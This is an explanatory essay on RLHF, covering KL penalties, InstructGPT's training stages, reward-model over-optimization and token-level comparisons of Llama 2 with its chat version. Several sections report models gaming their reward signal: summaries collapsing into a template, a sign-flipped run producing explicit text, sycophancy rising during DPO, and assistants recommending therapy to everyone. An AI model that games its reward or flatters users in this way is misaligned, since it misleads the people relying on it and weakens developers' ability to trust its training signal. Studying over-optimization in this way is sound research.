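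Labelers even preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts. They liked the copying model less than a program that returned the text's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copied text as a quick way to verify accuracy. OpenAI acknowledged in its public announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

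The prior played a large part in this behavior, though it looks like approval-seeking. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and reinforcement learning made copying common. Before this training, GPT-2 opened 10% of its news summaries with the article's first three words, and afterward it did so in 78%. A shift of that size requires a KL divergence of only about 1.2 nats.

The outcome depended on the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on a version of GPT-2 that had first learned to imitate human-written summaries, which rarely copy. The resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit and 30% for news. Labelers preferred the copying model in 80% of the Reddit comparisons and 74% of the news ones, so reinforcement learning had not led the model that first imitated human summaries to the behavior its raters preferred. This is good evidence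 for the imitation view, at least for training runs of that length. The model that followed the raters less closely also produced something more like a summary, though a less accurate one.

### The run with the signs reversed

While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced an error that flipped the sign of the reward. They say this would usually produce incoherent text, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language as training pushed it toward the lowest possible scores.

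The paper doesn't work through the algebra, but the likeliest explanation is that one reversal hit the whole training signal and the other hit the penalty inside it. Training was supposed to maximize the average of $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Reversing all of that gives $-r+\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which pays the model for moving away from the reference policy and so rewards gibberish. A second reversal of the penalty restores its proper sign:

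$$-r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},\qquad\text{with the optimum}\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\beta}$$

The prior is the same as in a correct run, and only the sign of the exponent differs. Training therefore pushed the model toward whatever its raters marked lowest among the things it might plausibly write. The task was to produce positive sentiment, and labelers were told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. Some of the novels it had learned from presumably contained such scenes. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggests giving labelers a way to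 halt a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull.

This was an accident in a single run, and Ziegler and colleagues give no measurements of it. Still, it separates the effects of the prior and the reward more cleanly than most planned experiments do. The text kept the fluency it got from the prior, but its direction reversed with the reward. Someone who looked only at the KL divergence might have missed the problem, because the divergence measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction. The imitation view describes the run accurately, since people do write text of that kind, so being close to human writing does not make a model's output safe.

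### InstructGPT's two anchors

After a second summarization project in 2020, OpenAI applied the method to whatever its customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with $\beta=0.02$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and labelers prefer one of them 52.5% of the time, the optimal policy at this setting would make that answer about 150 times as likely as the other. Such a policy is closer to an approval maximizer than to an imitator. If InstructGPT stayed near its reference policy, it did so partly because it was trained for a limited time.

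The penalty did matter, though. OpenAI varied $\beta$ and asked labelers to rate the resulting models. Ratings were best when $\beta$ was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when it was 0 or 2.

OpenAI trained one SFT model for sixteen passes through the demonstrations, picked it by reward score, and used it as a point of comparison. The KL penalty measured distance from a different model, the reference policy, which had two passes through the demonstrations with 10% pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI chose the reference policy's learning rate by how well the model predicted both kinds of text, so it was not selected for rater approval.

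The second anchor was the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in to offset lower scores on standard tests. Training used eight passages of this text for every answer the reward model scored, with $\gamma=27.8$. The scores below are from models given a few worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the continuation of a text that makes sense.

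| Test | GPT-3, 175B | SFT, 175B | RL without pretraining text, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |

The pretraining text repaired most of the damage without making labelers like the model less. But with no worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT still scored only 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Nearly all of that loss had already appeared in the SFT model.

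Increasing $\beta$ was a simpler fix, but it failed. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, OpenAI raised the coefficient to 2.0, a hundred times the normal value, and measured distance from GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't recover. This is probably because the penalty is averaged over the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it restrains the model on similar requests but only indirectly affects how it reads, for example, a passage about census figures. A low penalty therefore means only that the model is close to the reference policy on the prompts used in training.

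### How much each stage added

OpenAI's labelers compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT directly with its predecessors. One of these was GPT-3 with a prefix of examples meant to get it to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prefix, and they used the one that earned the highest reward score.

| InstructGPT against | Labelers preferred InstructGPT | Gap in log-odds |
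|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 with the prefix | 71% (±4) | 0.90 |
| The SFT model | 73.4% (±2) | 1.01 |

Log-odds, unlike percentages, can be subtracted from one another if we assume, as the reward model does, that each model has a single quality score. On that assumption, demonstrations account for 0.72 of the 1.73 log-odds gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other 1.01, or 58%. Given the margins of error, reinforcement learning's share could be anywhere from a little under half to about three quarters.

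This is a rough estimate. Taken literally, the table puts GPT-3 with a prefix slightly ahead of the SFT model, while OpenAI's charts show the SFT model ahead, but the difference is within the noise. "Reinforcement learning" here also includes the extra pretraining text, although that had little effect on preferences. The last stage trains the model to please labelers, so it should look best on a test of what labelers like. Overfitting to particular people doesn't seem to explain the result, because labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

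Even with generous allowances, the final RL stage made more than a minor difference to users. Christiano's opinion that good imitation works nearly as well looks somewhat too strong for this model, though labelers still preferred the SFT answer in more than a quarter of comparisons.

When a task required the model to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the improvement came from the demonstrations. *How RLHF actually works*, a commentary by Nathan Lambert on Interconnects, points out that the reinforcement learning step increased such fabrication compared with the SFT model.

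TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, shows the opposite pattern. GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of the questions, and the SFT model to 27%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 69%, or 75% without the pretraining text. The result is awkward for a simple version of the imitation view, because an imitator would be expected to repeat popular misconceptions, and training on approval removed much of that error.

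### A small model that people liked better

In the paper's most quoted result, labelers also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. By the labelers' ratings, a little human feedback improved the model at least as much as a hundredfold increase in size.

Labelers preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3 because it did what they had asked, but the feedback didn't make it as capable, as the last column of the benchmark table shows. It answered reading questions worse than the large GPT-3, translated French much worse, and was far worse at judging which continuation of a text made sense. It scored only 29% on TruthfulQA.

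Other observations fit this. OpenAI's fine-tuning data was at least 96% English, but InstructGPT could write a story when asked in French for one about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded to the same request with three more story requests in French, so both models could write French. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 in one sample wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped, although it answers that question properly about half the time. Making it answer properly every time takes a divergence of 0.69 nats and no new knowledge of programming.

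The computing budget also suggests that the adjustment was small. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), the SFT stage took 4.9, and reinforcement learning with the pretraining text took 60. The two later stages together used less than 2% as much computation as training GPT-3.

Lambert interprets this kind of evidence as elicitation. In his online textbook, the RLHF Book, he compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. The chassis sets most of the car's potential, and the team then gets much more speed from it over a season. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little except the post-training. He rejects the stronger claim that post-training is superficial and only selects a format. He thinks that claim fails most clearly for models that learn long chains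 of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

Elicitation seems the best summary of InstructGPT too. The two readings of the paper are compatible, because a change can be small for the model but large for its users. Pretraining supplied the languages, the facts and the ability to write code. The demonstrations and the reward changed which of those abilities a plain request would bring out. Before that, users had been getting the wrong ones about half the time or more.

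The reward also made InstructGPT hedge more. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed factors and possible outcomes. OpenAI suspected that this hedging came partly from its instructions to labelers, which told them to reward humility about what one knows. People write evasive answers, so a model trained to imitate them could already produce some, but hedging became prominent because the reward model exaggerated the preference for humility.

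### What open developers do now

Later developers have replaced most parts of InstructGPT's method. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the best-documented examples. Its post-training consists of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter chat version was fine-tuned on about 2.2 million example answers, compared with about 13,000 for InstructGPT. Many of those 2.2 million came from OpenAI's models, so at this stage Olmo 3 was largely imitating other assistants.

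The preferences are mostly synthetic as well. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of the comparisons, each of which pairs an answer from a large model with one from a very small model and labels the large model's answer as better. GPT-4.1 judged others. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users still more than doubled during the DPO stage and remained high afterwards, so a model can evidently become more sycophantic without human raters.

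*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further supervised training on only the preferred answers from a set of comparison pairs lowered the reasoning model's scores on every evaluation, while DPO on the same pairs raised them. Reinforcement learning also worked better starting from the DPO model than from the SFT model.

The KL penalty has changed too. In the recipe for the previous generation, as reproduced in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the penalty measured distance from a frozen copy of the model each reinforcement learning stage started from. The reference model therefore changed with every stage, and the penalty didn't count drift from earlier stages. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty.

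*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a newer pipeline, from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, in which even the order of the stages is different. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic. After pretraining, the developers train five copies of the largest model by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of work, such as search or scientific reasoning, and an automatic verifier scores the results. They then merge the five into one model and finish with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The reinforcement learning takes 4.7 days and the fine-tuning 8.6. The outline of this process includes no step in which people compare answers. Because imitation comes last, there is no SFT model at the start of reinforcement learning that a penalty could keep the policy close to.

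## How far a model can follow a reward model before quality falls

Between its GPT-2 experiments and InstructGPT, OpenAI trained larger models to summarize Reddit posts and deliberately over-optimized some of them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues started from a reference policy that imitated the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then ran PPO with a range of KL coefficients against a reward model trained on about 47,000 human comparisons, and asked labelers to compare each resulting model's summaries with the human-written ones.

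A little training against the reward model improved the summaries. As the models moved further from the reference policy, labelers' ratings of the summaries levelled off and then fell, while the reward model still predicted improvement. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences.

The paper includes summaries from a model that had moved about 250 nats from its starting policy. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and the human summary said so in a sentence. The over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a demand for change and a "pls". The other over-optimized summaries follow nearly the same template. Somebody "stubbornly" does something despite an attempted compromise, this has two kinds of negative effects, and the writer begs for help ("pls halp").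 Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post.

At 250 nats, a typical summary is more than $10^{108}$ times as likely under the trained model as under the reference policy. The summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the difference is over 5 nats per token. This model was an approval maximizer in nearly all respects. In a separate test, a reward model of the same size preferred summaries with "What should I do?" added at the end about two thirds of the time, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Training seems to have turned a small bias like this into a fixed part of the template the model's summaries followed.

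OpenAI's final models moved much less from their starting points. With the reward model and starting point held fixed, a $\beta$ of 0.10 gave a divergence of 3.8 nats, 0.07 gave 9.4 and 0.05 gave 19.0. The two final models, trained at 0.05 with a better reward model, diverged by 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion). Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

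### Reward and the square root of distance

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that in the early part of this curve, the reward model's score was roughly linear in the square root of the KL divergence for each training run. They trained assistants at Anthropic with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel.

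Their explanation is that a small change in a policy's probabilities changes the average reward in proportion, but changes the divergence only in proportion to its square, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when the two policies are identical. The formula for the optimal policy gives the slope. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward under the reference policy, then for large $\beta$

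$$\text{gain}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{gain}\approx\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

In the example with three answers about career ideas, $\sigma$ is 0.53. At $\beta=2$ the divergence is 0.05 nats, so the predicted gain is 0.17 points. The actual gain is 0.18.

The straight line is weak evidence on a question close to the imitation view, whether RLHF teaches a model new skills or only concentrates it on some of the things it already did. Bai and colleagues suggested that a run might count as the second kind for as long as the line stays straight. But if rewards happen to follow a normal distribution, the relation $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ holds exactly at every distance, however drastic the change in behaviour. The line also describes only the score that training is pushing up.

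Bai and colleagues tested whether that score could be trusted by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored the policy with both. The scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model that the policy wasn't trained against gave lower scores. This gap appeared at every model size, though larger reward models were more robust. The test probably understates the problem, because two reward models built the same way can share mistakes.

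Some of Anthropic's earlier assistants also over-optimized, recommending therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. People do write such advice, so no single answer would look inhuman, but the assistants gave it to everybody. The KL penalty could have done little to prevent this. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and the paper says it might be "wholly unnecessary".

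### A gold reward in place of people

Tracing the whole curve with human labelers would be expensive because each point needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labelers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation.

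They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, against each proxy. They did this in two ways, by PPO and by best-of-n with $n$ as high as 60,000, and recorded how the gold reward changed. Two formulas fitted the results well. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted, with different values for the two methods. (They write them as $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The constant $a$ is the initial rate of improvement, at least for best-of-n, and $b$ determines how quickly the improvement wears off.

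Gao and colleagues chose these formulas as the best of several they tried, rather than deriving them from a theory. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

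To find the peak of the best-of-n curve, set its slope to zero:

$$R'(d)=a-2bd=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=\frac{a}{2b},\qquad \mathrm{KL}^*=\frac{a^2}{4b^2},\qquad R(d^*)=\frac{a^2}{4b}$$

The gold reward falls back to its starting level at $d=a/b$, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its divergence. With the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1, and the gain is gone by 16 nats. The peak corresponds to sampling about 150 answers and keeping the top-scoring one. At 16 nats, the same method would sample about 24 million answers and do no better than taking the first.

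For reinforcement learning, the same steps put the peak at $\log d=a/b-1$. The gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak, so the decline is more gradual.

With larger proxies, quality peaked later and higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy size, and only $b$ changed, falling smoothly as the proxy grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, but training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

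Policy size had little effect on how far the policy could be optimized before quality fell. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was about as large. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian reading of RLHF may explain their result, since a larger policy is a better model of the human demonstrations, and so a better prior, but doesn't put more pressure on the reward. This explanation fits the imitation view well, but the result comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which the tested models were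 not.

### Why the curve turns down

Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. An answer with a high proxy score then owes part of it to luck. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. That is disappointing, but the gold reward still goes up. (The conclusion can fail if large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows.)

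Quality declines only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when more text makes an answer worse. They had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones. They attribute most of $b$ to errors of this kind and $a$ to the ordinary noise.

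They also print the answers that best-of-n picked for a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with only 12 million parameters:

| n | Answer selected | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole bored in rock to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
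| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a structural weakness | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy selected the right answer by $n=10$, but at larger $n$ it selected a series of confident definitions instead. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and the gold reward for this one recovers at the end. However, the gold reward in the last row is higher for the pothole than for the sponge, and a person would presumably disagree. The experiment measures how far a proxy can be trusted to stand in for the gold model. It doesn't measure how far the gold model is from human judgement, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

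### What a nat buys

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed this with human labelers, who rated PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally when their average reward was equal, although the PPO policy was further from the reference. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of $n$, but each PPO step changes the policy left by the previous step, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement affects neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward.

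Best-of-n, by contrast, produces output close to that of the best possible policy at the same divergence, as *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves for a simplified setting. Beirami and colleagues show that its trade-off between reward and divergence is better than the usual KL formula suggests. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 answers averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and no policy at the same divergence can average more than 3.44.

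A KL divergence in nats is hard to interpret without knowing the optimization method. A PPO model 20 nats from its reference policy may have followed its reward model no more closely than a best-of-n policy at 5 nats. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of against divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The rise in proxy reward may be as useful as KL divergence for assessing the claim that the push toward approval is small.

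Gao and colleagues also repeated the PPO runs with different KL coefficients and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A higher coefficient made the run settle at a shorter distance, but a run without any penalty had the same gold reward when it passed that distance. This casts some doubt on the claim that the penalty is what keeps RLHF mild. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance without measurably improving the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them. They set the coefficient to zero in all their other experiments for this reason.

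On this evidence, the penalty works like early stopping. This fits InstructGPT's poor ratings at a coefficient of zero, because a run of fixed length moves the model further from its starting point without the penalty. But a developer who stops the run at the right moment should get the same quality without it. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to their settings. They also couldn't explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty.

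Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reran the experiment with open models, flipping 25% of the labels for realism because human labelers disagree about that often. With a single proxy, the KL penalty prevented the decline only at a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. They also trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. When they used the lowest of the five scores as the reward, or lowered the reward according to how much the five disagreed, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably hurting performance. Disagreement among the five gives some indication of which departures from the reference policy to distrust, whereas the KL penalty discourages them all equally, including those the reward model is right about.

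### How general the curve is

Quality also rises and then falls in methods without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes with DPO and two related methods, at seven values of $\beta$ each, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose with divergence up to a point and then fell. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, though a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n formula, did about as well. Runs with a small $\beta$ often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, diverged furthest and deteriorated almost at once.

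Most of these curves use a model as the judge, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a test with human judges. They found that a model trained with ordinary PPO had improved after 79 steps but had become much worse by step 158, while its proxy reward kept rising.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what causes the decline. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human labelers with language models, best-of-n kept improving while the simulated labelers were consistent, and the decline appeared only after the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Gao's gold model labeled without error, yet the gold reward still fell. His proxies were all smaller than the gold model, some two thousand times smaller, so they probably couldn't have fully represented its preferences.

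The obvious remedy is to collect fresh comparisons, because they correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round, which is optimistic for large $k$. Bai and colleagues trained one assistant partly on comparisons of its predecessors' answers and another on the same number of comparisons, all of them older. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the first. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimization shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

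### How much movement the data can justify

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how their constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied one in September 2026. They prove, for a simplified model of the problem, that

$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The symbols mean the following:

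- $\Delta$ is the average gain in gold reward over the reference policy.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across possible answers.
- $K$ is the KL budget, the largest average divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows, in nats.
- $M$ is the number of comparisons.
- $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to any one prompt. A larger $p$ means that comparisons made for one prompt tell us more about others.

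The model assumes that each possible answer's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and that the reference policy chooses among relevant answers without regard to reward. The comparisons are also fixed before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt.

The proof establishes two separate limits, and the lower one applies. The first concerns movement. A standard inequality relates the average of a quantity under one distribution to its behaviour under another and the KL divergence between them. Applied to the gold reward, it gives, for every positive number $t$,

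$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The upper bound on the gold reward therefore follows the same square-root relation as before.

The second limit is the amount of information in the comparisons. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and contain no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside the data gains nothing on average. Of the answers in the data, an average of at most $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew the exact gold reward of each relevant answer could only pick the highest, or choose an answer outside the data if all were below average. With normally distributed rewards, the expected gain is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. A better reward model can't exceed this limit, because the argument doesn't depend on how anyone uses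 the comparisons.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, as Gao did, and one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. Then $2pM$ is 200, and $\log 201$ is 5.3. With a budget of 2 nats, the gain can be at most $2\sigma$, and the limit comes from the budget rather than the amount of data. The ceiling rises with the budget until 5.3 nats, then stays at $3.26\sigma$. A budget of 20 nats would allow $6.3\sigma$ if movement were the only constraint. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the useful budget to 7.6 nats and the ceiling to $3.90\sigma$, which is 20% higher.

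Aouad and colleagues also show that, with suitably chosen comparisons, a policy can come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the ceiling when both the budget and the data are large. They conclude that developers should let $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$. Beyond that point the ceiling stays flat, so it doesn't predict a fall in quality. Quality falls in practice because a real policy follows a reward model with errors, whereas the theorem's ceiling applies even to a policy that makes perfect use of the data.

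To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and noted the highest gold reward it reached. They then checked which function of $M$ best described these peaks. The figures are the share of variation explained ($R^2$), using ten amounts of data for each row:

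| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 4B, no noise | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment convincingly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root, but is less decisive between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$, which fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Either way, returns diminish very fast. The results held up when best-of-n was replaced by reweighting the sampled answers with the formula for the optimal KL-penalized policy. The rule also doesn't seem to depend on the assumption that gold rewards are normally distributed, since the actual ones weren't quite normal. But the experiment used no human labels and didn't involve training a policy. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, with 300 comparisons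 for each, so some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

The theorem provides a new argument for the imitation view. People usually justify keeping the adjustment mild as a precaution against a flawed reward model. If Aouad and colleagues are right, a finite set of human judgements also can't justify much more than a mild adjustment, since a hundredfold increase in comparisons adds at most 4.6 nats to the distance worth moving. Beyond that distance, a model moves further from human writing with no additional information about what people like.

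Developers can't calculate the right KL budget from the formula alone, because nobody knows $p$ for a real assistant and some of the divergence PPO produces comes from changes that don't raise the reward. Stiennon's final reward models were trained on 64,832 comparisons. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt ($p=1$), the formula would put the useful limit at 11.8 nats. Yet the final policies moved 14 and 18 nats and labelers liked them, probably because much of that movement was incidental. To find the peak for a particular model, developers still need people, or a much better judge than the proxy, to rate its answers during training, because the proxy reward rises both before and after the peak.

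## Llama 2 and its chat version compared token by token

The KL divergence of a whole answer doesn't show which words changed. To find out, researchers need the same model before and after tuning. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 as both a base model and a chat version trained with SFT and RLHF, and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) compared the two token by token.

The chat model first answered a question, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position in the answer, the base model then received the question and everything the chat model had written up to that point, and ranked the possible next tokens. The chat model's token counted as unshifted if the base model ranked it first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

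Over 1,000 test questions, the base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other pairs of similar size, and the 2024 conference version of *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* gives the exact shares:

| Base model | Tuned model | Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
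| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 Chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna | SFT only | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Instruct | SFT only | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The paper's text gives the shifted share for these pairs as 5–7%, but the 92.2% figure leaves 7.8%, which is outside that range. The 5–8% range in its conclusion is the one to use. The 77.7% and 92.2% figures apply only to the Llama 2 Chat pair.

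Two of the three tuned models had no reward training at all, and they still shifted about two thirds as many tokens as Llama 2 Chat. It is tempting to treat the three-point gap between Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, which share a base model, as the reward's contribution. But their developers used different demonstrations, and Lin and colleagues scored each model on its own answers. To isolate the reward, one would have to compare Llama 2 Chat with its own SFT model. (Researchers have since made stage-by-stage comparisons of other models to see where their values come from.)

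### Which tokens moved

When asked for the smallest dog breed, the chat model named the Chihuahua and gave its weight and length. Nearly all of those words were unshifted. Shifted tokens were mostly greetings and thanks ("Hello", "Thank"), connectives ("However", "Additionally"), openings of lists, and words used in refusals ("cannot", "sorry", "apologize"). The end-of-answer marker is also among the frequently shifted tokens in all three pairs. Base models tend to continue after a complete answer, for example by making up another question.

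The chat model's predictions differed most from the base model's at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's chosen token ranked in the base model's top five on average, and the KL divergence between the two models' predictions kept falling as the answer went on.

Lin and colleagues concluded that tuning mainly teaches a style, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from pretraining. The claim about knowledge seems right for questions like the one about dogs. Whether tuning mainly teaches style depends on what counts as style. Their list of stylistic tokens includes "Great", as in "Great question", which a user might reasonably call flattery.

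Agreement on 92% of tokens can also go with a distance of much more than a few nats. At the rates in the table, a 300-token answer from Llama 2 Chat contains about 23 shifted tokens and 44 marginal ones. A token ranked fourth or lower has a probability of at most 25% under the base model, and one ranked second or third has at most 50%. If the chat model is nearly certain of each of its choices, those 67 tokens alone make the answer at least 60 nats more likely than it was under the base model. The true figure may be lower, because the chat model isn't certain of every choice.

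A token's probability can also change a lot when it remains the top choice. Suppose the base model assigns its top choice a probability of 60% at each of ten positions, and the chat model assigns the same choices 99%. All ten tokens are unshifted, but the base model writes that exact sequence 0.6% of the time and the chat model 90% of the time, a difference of 5 nats in log probability.

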